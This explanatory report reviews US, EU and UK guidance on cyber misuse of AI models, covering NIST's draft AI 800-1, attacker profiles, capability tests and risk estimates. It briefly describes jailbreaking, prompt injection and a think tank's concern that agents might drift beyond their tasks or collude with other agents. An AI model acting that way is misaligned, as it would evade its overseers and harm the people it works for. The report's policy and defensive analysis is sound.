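# Cyber misuse of AI models in government guidance: threat actors, capability tests and safeguards

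## What is cyber misuse of an AI model, and which governments have issued guidance on it?

Cyber misuse of an AI model means using it to attack computer systems or to help someone attack them. The models at issue are large general-purpose ones, which can answer questions, draft letters and write software. A model that can find weak spots in a program can do so for the company that wrote it or for a criminal who wants to break into it. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have all published documents on how to limit this misuse.

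In the United States, the main guidance for model developers is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1. It comes from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Most of the document covers misuse of any kind, including help with biological and chemical weapons, but Appendix E covers only cyber misuse.

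### The basic terms, in one request for help with code

In Appendix E, the U.S. AI Safety Institute describes cyber misuse risk as the risk that someone uses a model to assist with or automate malicious offensive cyber activities, with potentially significant effects on public safety, national security or economic security. Because the definition includes "assist with", it covers an attacker who has a model write a convincing phishing email (a message that tricks its reader into giving up a password, for example) and does everything else by hand, as well as one who has a model attack a company's network unsupervised. Because the activity must be "malicious", the definition excludes testers whom companies pay to break into their systems, even if they take the same steps with the same model.

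Suppose someone asks a model to find security flaws in a website's login code, and the model flags a line that builds a database query directly from whatever a visitor types. This flaw is a vulnerability, a weakness in software that an attacker can use. It is an SQL injection vulnerability, a kind that is common in web software. An exploit is the code or technique that uses a vulnerability. Here it would be text typed into the login box that makes the database return private records. A vulnerability is a zero-day if the software's makers do not yet know about it or have not yet fixed it.

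That request alone doesn't show whether it is misuse, because a programmer who wants to check her own work and a thief who wants the customer records could send the same lines with the same question. The definition depends on intent and consequences, and the model's developer usually sees neither, at least when the model has to answer. A developer therefore cannot apply the definition by looking at requests one at a time. I would not call this a defect, since any definition of misuse has to mention purpose.

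In the example so far, a person does the work between the model's answer and any attack, but an agent takes over much of that work. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an agent as a system that can interact with an environment, receive information and carry out actions on its own towards a specified goal. (The NSA is the National Security Agency, and CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks.) Such a system typically consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and repeated turns. Given the login code, an agent could run the program, try one input after another, read the error messages and continue until a query succeeded.

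To find out whether a model can do this, testers often give it a capture-the-flag task. They might put the login program on an isolated machine, hide a string of characters (the "flag") in its database, and check whether the agent retrieves it. A computer can score the result, so the test is easy to repeat. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also lists a much easier test, similar to the opening request, in which the model looks for security flaws in short snippets of code. A model that fails this test is unlikely to find vulnerabilities in realistic software, but passing doesn't establish that a model can.

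Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools and models already make possible. Ordinary scanning software can find many SQL injection flaws, so a model that finds one more gives an attacker little. A model adds much more if it finds a flaw in an operating system or firewall that only a few specialists could have spotted. The institute applies its guidelines to this added risk and tells developers to include existing models in the comparison. The same model's marginal risk can therefore be high if it is released first and low if several equally capable models are already available.

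The institute also distinguishes theft of a model from misuse of it. It uses "unauthorized access" for breaking in to obtain the model itself, and "unauthorized use" for a customer abusing a legitimate account, for instance by jailbreaking the model (wording requests to get round its refusals). Either can lead to a cyber attack, but a developer needs ordinary computer security to guard against theft and some control over the model's answers to guard against abuse by customers.

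The guidelines do not cover accidents. Misuse also differs from harmful actions that an agent takes without instruction from its operator or an adversary. NIST, NSA and CISA address such actions in their October 2026 practices. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies count an action as instructed if it results from a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants for the agent to read and mistake for an order.

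### Which models count as dual-use

The term "dual-use foundation model" comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order set several conditions, and a model has to meet all of them:

- Its developer trained it on broad data, generally with self-supervision, a method in which the model learns from the data itself without human labels.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
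- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well, or someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The order gave three examples of the last condition. One was about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another was about models that evade human control. The cyber example was a model that enables powerful attacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities across many different targets.

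That clause is narrower than the account of cyber misuse in Appendix E. A model that found the flaw in the login code but could not exploit it would not fit the example, and neither would a model whose only relevant ability was writing phishing emails. The order introduced its examples with "such as", so a model could still qualify on other grounds.

A model with safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests, still meets the definition, which depends on what the model can do or could do after an easy modification. This seems right for cyber misuse, since an attacker may well start by getting round the refusals. The size condition is harder to defend if capability is what matters, because it would exclude a small, specialised model that was excellent at finding flaws. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges in a footnote that people can misuse many smaller models in harmful ways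 too.

### From executive order to unfinished draft

Executive Order 14110 also directed the Secretary of Commerce to establish guidelines for AI red-teaming, the practice of having people attack a system to find its flaws. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's NIST, took on the work and first produced *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). NIST announced it on 26 July 2024 and accepted comments until 9 September, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). The July draft already listed automated offensive cyber operations among the known risks for developers to consider. But its only appendices were a glossary and a list of example safeguards, so it offered little specific to hacking.

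The second draft followed on 15 January 2025. In *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST credited feedback from more than 70 experts and said it had added appendices on measuring misuse risk, on chemical and biological misuse, and on cyber misuse. It had also put more weight on marginal risk, adapted the guidelines to open models (whose weights, the trained parameters, anyone can download), and written new material for companies other than the original developer.

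The two drafts also differ on risk thresholds. In July 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute asked each developer to identify a level of misuse risk it considered unacceptable, and to define a threshold for every threat profile, meaning each combination of attacker, task, method and harm on its list. In January 2025 the institute instead asked developers to match the capabilities they expected with suitable mitigations, and to consider the risk in light of their own tolerances. Developers still need some idea of how much risk is too much, but the January draft no longer devotes a practice to setting that level in advance. Outsiders would have found a fixed level easier to check than a general tolerance.

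President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, five days after the second draft came out. NIST continued the consultation, updating its notice on 4 February and still inviting comments until 15 March. As a basis for the work, the institute had also cited the National AI Initiative Act, a statute that no president can revoke by order, and an October 2024 national security memorandum that directed it to write guidance on testing. The definition of a dual-use model remains in the draft's glossary, with the note that it applies "for the purposes of these guidelines only".

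No final version of NIST AI 800-1 appears to exist. When it was nine months old, Digital Policy Alert's tracking page, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, listed nothing later than the close of comments on 15 March 2025. The document is therefore best described as a draft, and its recommendations as proposals that NIST put out for comment.

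The institute has changed its name twice. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* presents this change as a turn away from "safety", and MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* places it almost a year before the end of May 2026. CAISI kept testing models under the new name. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models the public had not yet seen, and had made new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

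By October 2026 the body had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and other non-statutory documents. In US government texts from late 2026, "SI agent" therefore means what earlier texts called an AI agent, and does not imply that the system surpasses humans.

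### What the draft asks of developers

The U.S. AI Safety Institute organises its guidelines around seven objectives:

1. Identify potential misuse risk: before building the model, work out who might misuse it, how, and with what harm.
2. Plan to manage misuse risk: decide which mitigations the expected capabilities will require, and allow time and money for them.
3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary: guard the weights against thieves and insiders.
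4. Measure misuse risk: test what the model can do, and have red teams try to defeat its safeguards.
5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployment: add safeguards, and change or delay the release if they do not suffice.
6. Monitor and respond to misuse: look for abuse after release, and have a plan for dealing with it.
7. Disclose misuse risk management practices: publish reports on the risks and the measures against them, and share incidents.

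These objectives include twenty practices, each with more specific recommendations and examples of records a developer could keep. A developer may replace a practice with one of its own, but the institute suggests that it then document why the alternative works at least as well, which gives outside readers reasoning they can challenge. Appendix E adds detail where developers need specific knowledge of hacking, mainly for identifying threats (the first objective) and measuring a model's abilities (the fourth).

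All of this guidance is voluntary. The institute acknowledges that the methods are at an early stage, that some objectives may not be achievable with current science, and that a model can be misused even if its developer follows every practice.

The guidelines are mainly for initial developers, the organisations that first build a model. These developers know most about the model's design and basic abilities, can act early, and control how it first reaches other people. The January draft also gives shorter advice to others, including cloud companies, websites that host models for download, businesses that build applications on someone else's model, outside testers and government agencies. For example, a business that builds a coding assistant on another company's model may inherit that model's risks, and can raise or lower them through its choices about safeguards and customers.

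### Guidance from Europe and Britain, and for organisations under attack

The European Union's corresponding text is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. It is also voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet legal duties under the EU's AI Act. It lists cyber offence among the risks that makers of the most capable models must assess.

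Britain has mainly contributed evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests frontier models (the most capable at the time) and publishes the results, along with research on safeguards. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, publishes assessments of how AI is changing the threat from hackers, and advises organisations on defence.

NIST has a separate draft for organisations that face these attacks, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, NIST IR 8596 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). It builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing security, and sets out AI-related priorities under the framework's six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. NIST developed the profile through a workshop in April 2025 and three working sessions that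 summer. It released a preliminary draft, which precedes the first full public draft, in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026.

Megas and colleagues divide the subject into three areas. "Secure" covers protecting an organisation's own AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI in cyber defence, and "Thwart" covers resilience against attackers who use AI. Only "Thwart" deals with cyber misuse in the sense of NIST AI 800-1, but it is for a different audience. In the login example, AI 800-1 is for the company whose model reads the code, while "Thwart" is for the website's owner, who cannot control the model's answers and has to fix the flaw, or limit the damage, before someone exploits it.

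In December 2026, CISA also issued guidance for defenders. It called for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents, which government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure were facing more often (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

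## Which attackers and which attacks should developers plan for?

The same answer from a model can be nearly worthless to one attacker and very valuable to another. In Appendix E, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers group the likely attackers, describe the attacks that would do serious damage, and then look for the model abilities that would make those attacks easier. These steps give developers threat profiles and some basis for deciding what to test.

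### Grouping attackers by motive and skill

The institute recommends sorting attackers into broad groups whose members do similar things. Developers cannot predict what each individual hacker would do with their models, and hackers differ too much to be treated alike. Network defenders already group attackers this way, mostly by motivation (the main purpose of their attacks) and sophistication (how far their expertise and resources let them craft their own techniques).

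The main division is between hackers associated with states and criminals who want money. State hackers may aim to spy, or to disrupt or destroy something. Criminals may use ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, or steal designs and other intellectual property. Both kinds range from groups with zero-days and custom-built tools to groups that use simpler methods and off-the-shelf software.

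The institute also names hacktivists, who attack for an ideological cause, and lone individuals who want to cause harm. Other actors sell zero-days or initial access, meaning a working way into an organisation's network. A seller may never attack the final victim, but it still needs its own profile because a model that helps a seller also helps all of its customers. Those customers include governments. In 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted that the threat from states would grow over the next five years as commercial suppliers met their demand for spyware and intrusion products, DIGIT reported.

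Attackers don't always fit one group. The NCSC's 2025 annual review described North Korean hackers, who work for a state, as seeking mainly to raise revenue, collect intelligence and offset sanctions, according to The Independent's *China and Russia posing ‘significant threat’ to UK in cyberspace, NCSC warns*. The review also described pro-Moscow hacktivists who operate outside formal state control but choose targets in countries that support Ukraine. Developers would do better to consider motive and skill separately than to rely on a label such as "state" or "criminal".

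Skilled groups do not always use their most advanced methods. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) notes that state-linked hackers in the incidents covered by the NCSC's 2026 review often exploited vulnerabilities that the victims could already have patched. A state that can get in through an old flaw has no reason to use a zero-day. A developer that tested only for zero-day discovery would therefore miss much of what state hackers do.

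The institute's list includes only human attackers. *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, recommends that NIST also treat the model itself as a possible insider threat, since an agent with legitimate access might drift beyond its intended task or even collude with other agents. It calls the research on this underdeveloped. The suggestion fits badly with a method that starts from an attacker's motives, but the think tank's related point about responsibility also applies to ordinary misuse. If agents act on each other's output over a long period, the link between what the original deployer intended and what happened weakens, which makes misuse harder to tell from accident.

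### Three routes to more harm

For each group, the developer asks which attacks would have a significant effect on public safety, national security or the economy. Examples include disrupting critical infrastructure, such as power stations and hospitals, and stealing intellectual property on a large scale. The institute expects many of the worst scenarios to involve familiar kinds of attack on a larger scale or with a higher success rate. It describes three ways a model could cause this.

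Automation lets attackers carry out more attacks with the same resources. Before an attack, they may have to spend days collecting public information about a company or adapting malware (malicious software) to its systems. If a model does this work, they can move on to another victim sooner.

Attainment makes an attack more likely to succeed, for example by giving attackers techniques they previously lacked the resources to use. The institute cites the high price of zero-days on the grey market as a sign that they are still expensive to develop and out of reach for many groups. Spearphishing is an example that takes fewer resources. The attacker writes to a specific person using details about their life or work. These emails may deceive more people than generic ones, but they take longer to write.

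Accessibility increases the number of people who can attempt an attack. The institute's example is a model that could coach a non-expert through each phase. Coaching a beginner takes a more reliable model than helping an expert, who can notice a wrong command and correct it. A beginner who gets a wrong answer at any stage may be stuck. A fairly unreliable model could therefore save a skilled group a lot of time and still be useless to a beginner.

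One ability can work by more than one route. If a model writes good spearphishing emails in seconds, a group that already wrote them by hand gains automation, and a group that could only send generic ones gains attainment. The developer has to know which group it has in mind before it can say what the ability adds. (The institute also uses the three terms to estimate how many extra attacks a model might cause.)

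### Why past worms and unprofitable targets matter

A developer that planned only for more of today's attacks would miss some important scenarios, so the institute suggests studying major past attacks and running war games with specialists. It says worms caused several of the most expensive cyberattacks in history, and cites press accounts of NotPetya and WannaCry. In most attacks, the number of victims is limited by how many hours the attackers can work. A worm avoids that limit because, once released, it copies itself from one machine to the next without anyone directing it. A model that gave real help with a single worm might therefore do more harm than one that gave slight help with thousands of phishing campaigns.

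History is less useful for predicting attacks that have not yet been worth making. Suppose a small manufacturer could pay a ransom of a few thousand pounds, but breaking in would take an expert two weeks. The expert can earn more elsewhere, so the manufacturer is fairly safe even if its security is poor. If an agent could do the same work for a few pounds, attacking the manufacturer and thousands of similar firms would become worthwhile. The institute recommends using economic models of cybercrime to find such targets, which are protected mainly by the cost of an expert's time and would not appear in a list of past victims.

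The institute thinks cyber misuse may be especially sensitive to scale because attackers who have automated a digital activity can repeat it without needing people to act in the physical world. Defenders could then face more attacks than they have the staff to handle.

### Finding the bottleneck

The institute advises developers to connect a scenario to a model by looking for bottlenecks, the steps that currently hold a particular group back. A model's ability matters most if it makes one of these steps easier. It matters less if attackers already have good software for the step, which the institute says is plentiful.

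Developers can use Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain to set out the stages of an attack in order, from studying the target to achieving the final objective. They can then find specific actions for each stage in ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques from the non-profit organisation MITRE. Government advisories on individual groups indicate which of those actions a given attacker favours.

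A moderately skilled criminal group might use rented or copied tools to extort money from a hospital. The attack would cause serious harm if doctors lost access to patient records. In outline, the group would have to choose the hospital, get into its network, extend its access from one computer to the important systems, copy or lock the data, and demand payment.

The developer considers these stages in turn. The group may already have software that locks files, so a model that writes more of it adds little. It may also buy initial access from a seller, in which case a model that finds ways in would help the seller more than the group. Suppose the group is short of skilled people who can find their way around an unfamiliar network. The developer would then worry about a model's ability to extend access across a network, and can test it in a cyber range, which is a simulated network. The test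 might start the agent on one ordinary computer and check whether it reaches a mock records system.

The institute lists several things to settle before designing such a test:

- The real task. The range should resemble a hospital's network closely enough for the result to mean something.
- The way the attacker would use the model. A person might ask it for advice at each step, or leave an agent to work alone.
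- The performance the attacker needs. On a copy of some software at home, an attacker can try an exploit hundreds of times, but on a closely watched remote system one mistake may give them away.
- The defences. A model that succeeds on an unguarded network might fail against intrusion detection, or it might adapt.

This analysis depends on the developer correctly guessing the group's bottleneck. If the group's main difficulty is getting in, the developer learns little about the danger from a reassuring result on the internal network. The institute admits elsewhere in the draft that a developer may also lack the expertise to imitate a well-resourced attacker. Groups change their methods too, so the institute asks developers to revise their profiles as evidence of real misuse arrives.

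### The same ability in the hands of criminals and states

A developer may need two profiles for one ability, such as automated vulnerability discovery. The entries below are illustrative but follow the distinctions in Appendix E.

| | Criminal group seeking ransoms | State group seeking secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Any organisation likely to pay | One ministry or defence supplier |
| Most useful flaw | A known flaw that many organisations have not patched | A zero-day in a hardened product that the target uses |
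| Cost of a failed attempt | Low, since there are other victims | High, since the target may start looking for intruders |
| Likely bottleneck | Staff time for each victim | Specialists who can find new flaws |
| Suitable test | Many ordinary flaws, with repeated attempts allowed | A few very hard flaws, with a penalty for false leads |

A model might do well on one of these tests and badly on the other. Its marginal risk could also differ between the state and the criminals, because the state may already employ people who can find zero-days and the criminals may not. But a state is more likely to turn a small improvement into a serious attack. A single score for "vulnerability discovery" would not show these differences.

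### Who gains most, according to the NCSC

Unlike the institute, the NCSC predicts which attackers will benefit most. Its May 2025 report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, covers AI in cyber intrusion but not influence operations. Its forecasts use fixed terms, such as "highly likely" and "realistic possibility", each standing for a range of probabilities.

The NCSC expected that, in the near term, only highly capable states would realise AI's full potential in advanced operations, because only they had the money, training data and expertise. It thought most other groups were almost certain to use or adapt commercial and open-source models. Skilled criminals were highly likely to work on getting round the safeguards of available models and turning the results into tools they could offer as a service. Novice criminals, hackers for hire and hacktivists would then improve "from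 a low base", mainly in opportunistic information gathering and disruption.

In the institute's terms, the NCSC expected states to gain in attainment and novices in accessibility, with skilled criminals as the suppliers. It considered AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development highly likely to be the most significant change. The time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and AI would almost certainly shorten it further. Skilled groups that could fine-tune a model (train it further for a purpose) or build their own were also highly likely to get better at finding zero-days.

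The emphasis on novices goes back to the NCSC's previous assessment, of January 2024. Digital Watch's *UK NCSC* summarises it as a warning that AI would lower the barriers for less skilled hackers and contribute to the global ransomware threat. By 2025 the NCSC said more about what advanced states could do. It also judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would still need to be involved. That forecast is probably the least reliable, because models have improved so much since.

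Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning in the NCSC's assessment, because the agency published its conclusions and probabilities with hardly any of the cases behind them. It combined classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources, and the minister who presented the assessment called it declassified intelligence, according to Tech Monitor. Still, the agency can observe hostile states in ways that no AI company or academic can, which is a good reason to take its view of them seriously.

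### What the international report found

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, finds strong evidence that both criminal groups and state-sponsored hackers actively use AI, but it does not rank them. Criminals can buy ready-made AI tools and AI-generated ransomware on underground markets, which lowers the skill they need. AI developers report that groups linked to governments have used their models to analyse disclosed vulnerabilities, avoid detection and write code for hacking tools.

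The report expresses much less confidence that any of this has made attacks more frequent or severe. Theft of data and credentials increased between 2024 and 2025, but the report describes AI's contribution as limited and probably secondary to other causes, although it says some attackers would be unlikely to act without AI. By contrast, it says AI very likely contributed to the increase in phishing and deepfakes. Better detection may explain part of any rise in recorded attacks.

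As of February 2026, the report described attacks in which people planned the operation, divided it into manageable parts and stepped in when something went wrong, while models did technical work such as writing code. Models still lost track of where they were in long attacks or failed to recover from simple errors, although attackers had automated 80–90% of the effort in an espionage campaign reported in November 2025. For the hospital scenario, this would have suggested that the bottleneck to watch was models' ability to carry out long, connected sequences of steps.

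The report and the NCSC differ partly because they had different aims. The NCSC was forecasting a threat to Britain and had to give probabilities, while the report was reviewing the published evidence and could leave a question open. They also had different evidence. Much of the public record on attackers' use of AI comes from companies that can see what customers do with their hosted models. These companies can't see what a state does with a model it built itself, or what any group does with an open-weight model on its own machines. The public evidence may therefore be weakest for the states that the NCSC expected to gain most. A lack of public cases is poor evidence against the NCSC's forecast, though it doesn't prove the forecast right.

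### The NCSC's newer forecasts, to 2028

The NCSC has since extended its forecasts to 2028. In a June 2026 speech, its chief executive, Richard Horne, called it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI against known flaws in old infrastructure technology by then, according to ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that the agency published an annual review and a separate report on AI-enabled threats in November 2026. According to The News International's *AI malware attacks likely within 2 years*, the review rates a ransomware attack on Britain with AI-powered malware as "highly likely" by 2028, with critical infrastructure most at risk.

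This goes further than the international report. In February, that report described malware that contacts an AI service while it runs. It considered the technique experimental and easy to disrupt, because the provider can suspend the attacker's account. The two assessments are compatible if the technique matures within two years. The NCSC could also mean a broader kind of "AI-powered malware".

The line between states and other attackers is also less sharp in the 2026 review than it was in 2025. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reported that Russian hackers have been adapting and retraining open-source models for their intelligence needs instead of building their own. A developer that releases open weights should therefore include states among the likely users, even if it assumes that the richest states have their own models.

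Recent incidents support the institute's emphasis on scale. techUK reports that the NCSC had not seen AI enable a new class of attack in the incidents it observed. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: exploitation of public-facing applications, exploitation of remote services, phishing, or misuse of valid accounts. These methods are an obvious starting point for test tasks, although they would not cover a novel attack.

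Incident data can also show who attacks now, which is a different question from who gains most from AI. Tabahriti (2026) reported for Reuters that ransomware and other crime were still the most common risk to organisations in April 2026, but that most of the gravest incidents came directly or indirectly from states. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and believed about 75% were linked to states. A developer would therefore put criminals first if it ranked its attacker profiles by frequency, but probably states if it ranked them by severity.

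The totals are harder to use. The NCSC counted 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, and in April 2026 Horne still spoke of about four a week, or roughly 200 a year. Yet the 2026 review gives 80 for the year to August 2026. The agency may have changed its definition, or the April average may have described an earlier period. Either way, the apparent fall is not good evidence that the threat has receded, and a developer could not safely use these counts alone as a baseline.

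## How is the added risk estimated?

Threat profiles describe which attacks a developer should worry about, but not how much worse a new model would make them. For each profile, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to estimate, either qualitatively or in numbers, how likely the harm is and how large it would be. Most existing frameworks help an organisation assess the threat to its own systems, whereas a model developer has to consider losses to anyone its users might attack.

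### One disaster or many ordinary attacks

The usual formula for risk multiplies impact by likelihood. The institute thinks this can work for a single event that is rare and very damaging. As an illustration, suppose experts believe that a worm causing $10 billion of damage has a 1% chance of appearing in any year, and that a new model would raise the chance to 1.5%. The model would then raise the expected loss from $100 million to $150 million a year, an increase of $50 million.

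That answer depends entirely on a difference of half a percentage point, and it's doubtful that anyone can tell a 1% chance from a 1.5% chance for something that has happened only a few times. If the true figure with the model is 2%, the added risk doubles. The institute suggests combining several independent expert estimates or drawing on past attacks, which helps correct individual errors but not errors that all the experts share. The $50 million is also an average, and in nearly all years the worm doesn't appear. A government that would have to cope with the $10 billion loss may care more about the probability than about the average.

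Multiplying impact by likelihood is much harder for a general rise in phishing or ransomware, because the developer would have to estimate a probability for each of a huge number of possible attacks. The institute suggests that the developer instead estimate the total current cost of a category of attack as a baseline, and then estimate how much the model would increase it.

For the baseline, the institute points to published loss data, such as the FBI's figures on internet crime and a 2018 White House estimate of what malicious cyber activity costs the US economy. It wants the baseline to match the threat profile, so a figure for all cybercrime would be little use for ransomware against hospitals. It also wants the baseline to include all the costs, such as any revenue a company loses while its systems are down, any customers it loses afterwards, and the money everyone spends on defence.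 For harms with no obvious price, such as damage to national security, the developer could use what governments already pay to prevent them, or measure them in something other than dollars.

### From time saved to attacks added

In the institute's one worked example, a model automates a task that takes 20% of the time needed for an attack, and the number of attacks rises by 25%.

The two percentages differ for a simple reason. Suppose an attack takes T hours and a group works H hours a year, so it makes H/T attempts. If the model takes over a share f of the work, each attempt takes the group only T × (1 − f) hours, and it can make H / (T × (1 − f)) attempts. Dividing the new number by the old one gives the multiplier:

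attempts with the model ÷ attempts without it = 1 / (1 − f)

With f = 20%, this is 1/0.8, or 1.25. If the extra attacks succeed as often and do as much damage as the old ones, losses also rise to 1.25 times the baseline, so the added risk is 0.25 times the baseline. For a category of attack that costs $400 million a year, the added risk would be $100 million a year.

The institute says that this assumes perfect efficiency. In practice someone probably has to check the model's work. If checking takes 5% of the original time, each attack needs 85% of the hours it used to, and the multiplier is 1/0.85, or about 1.18. The same arithmetic for larger shares looks like this:

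| Share of work automated | Attempts, with no checking | Attempts, if checking takes 5% of the original time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | × 1.25 | × 1.18 |
| 50% | × 2 | × 1.82 |
| 80% | × 5 | × 4 |
| 90% | × 10 | × 6.67 |

At 20%, a rough guess at f is good enough. Near the bottom of the table it isn't, because the difference between 80% and 90% doubles the number of attacks. The espionage campaign reported in November 2025, in which attackers automated 80–90% of the effort, falls in exactly this range. (Effort is not quite the same as time, and one campaign may not be typical.)

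A model can also bring in more attackers or make each attempt more likely to succeed. The institute suggests scaling the baseline for these effects too, but gives no combined example. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model increases the number of attackers by 30%, the attempts each one makes by 25%, and the success rate by 20%. Losses are then 1.3 × 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.95 times the baseline, so the added risk is 95% of the baseline. Adding the three percentages would give only 75%, because it leaves out that the new attackers also make more attempts and that all of those attempts succeed more often.

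### Why the simple multiplication goes wrong

The institute doesn't expect real effects to be this linear. Attackers presumably start with the easiest victims, so additional targets may be harder to break into than the average one so far. If the extra 25% of attacks succeeded only 60% as often as the others, successful attacks would rise by 15%. Lower costs may have the opposite effect by attracting people who previously didn't bother to attack.

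The combined example ignores that those newcomers will probably be less skilled. If they succeeded half as often as the experienced attackers, the multiplier would fall from 1.95 to about 1.73. The success rate depends on who the new attackers are, so a developer can't estimate it separately from the number of attackers and then multiply the two.

Defenders also respond. If software companies used the same model to fix flaws sooner, and the success rate of attacks fell by a fifth, that would cancel a 25% rise in attempts (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). Losses from attacks would return to their earlier level, but total costs would not, because the institute counts spending on defence as part of the harm. The institute asks developers to consider society's existing defences and to update their estimates if vulnerability to attack rises or falls, but it gives no method for predicting such changes.

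The baseline may be wrong too, which would throw off the estimate of added risk by the same proportion. If ransomware against hospitals really costs three times the published figure, the added risk is also three times the estimate, even if the developer's multiplier is correct. Where good data is missing, the institute again recommends collecting independent expert estimates.

### A calculation for nine kinds of attack

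Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, made a much more detailed calculation of this type. Murray and several of his co-authors work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. They modelled nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by an amateur to espionage by the best hacking unit of a leading state. In each one, the expected yearly loss is a product of four factors:

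number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

The first three correspond to the institute's accessibility, automation and attainment. The team called the increase over the baseline "uplift", which more generally means how much a model improves what someone can do.

To estimate the probability of success, the team divided each attack into tactics from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, such as getting into the network and moving across it. It assumed that an attacker has to succeed at every tactic, so it multiplied together the probability of each one given that the previous one had worked. The tactic least likely to succeed therefore has a large influence on the result. If a model raises the chance of one tactic from 80% to 90%, the whole attack becomes an eighth more likely to succeed, whereas raising a chance of 20% to 40% makes it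 twice as likely.

The baseline assumes that AI gives attackers no significant help. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper, recommends building it from historical frequencies and case studies and having experts review the result. For ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, Murray and colleagues began with about 700 affiliates, criminals who use a ransomware operator's tools and share the ransom. They assumed that about 200 of these were skilled groups of around ten people, 80 of the groups attacked firms of this size, 32 both locked and stole data, and about 10 got in through a software flaw.

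The team estimated that there were most likely ten groups, with a range of 1 to 40, and that each made 200 attempts a year, with a range of 75 to 500. Multiplying the most likely values gives 2,000 attempts a year, while the low ends give 75 and the high ends give 20,000. Both numbers are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but the spread shows how little is known about even a common and well-studied crime. Attackers don't publish their failures, and many victims keep quiet. One source the team found counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which the team calculated would mean roughly 160,000 a year for each criminal. The source had probably counted every phishing email or automated scan as an attempt.

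The team then connected what a model can do with these four factors. It used two sets of test tasks, Cybench (40 capture-the-flag tasks) and BountyBench (40 real vulnerabilities that companies had paid people to report). It picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each set and asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve them. No data links a test score to an amount of crime, so the experts had to use their judgement. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends this approach by pointing to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses expert estimates for the risks of power plants.

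The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They gave their estimates, discussed them in an online workshop and then estimated again. One scenario, ransomware against smaller firms, needed 50 estimates from each expert, every one with a range and reasons. That was too much work to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to answer as five different invented experts. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values. A computer repeatedly drew values from the estimated ranges to produce a distribution of losses for each scenario.

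With the best AI of October 2025, the expected loss was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and amateur phishing had the largest relative increase. Expected losses were higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both sets. The team found no consistent tendency for AI to help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse. It also found no clear sign that ransomware groups would move from small firms to large ones.

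Expected losses fell in the two remaining scenarios, top-level espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts said that current AI would mislead or hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average. The fall is therefore weak evidence that AI makes skilled attackers less effective.

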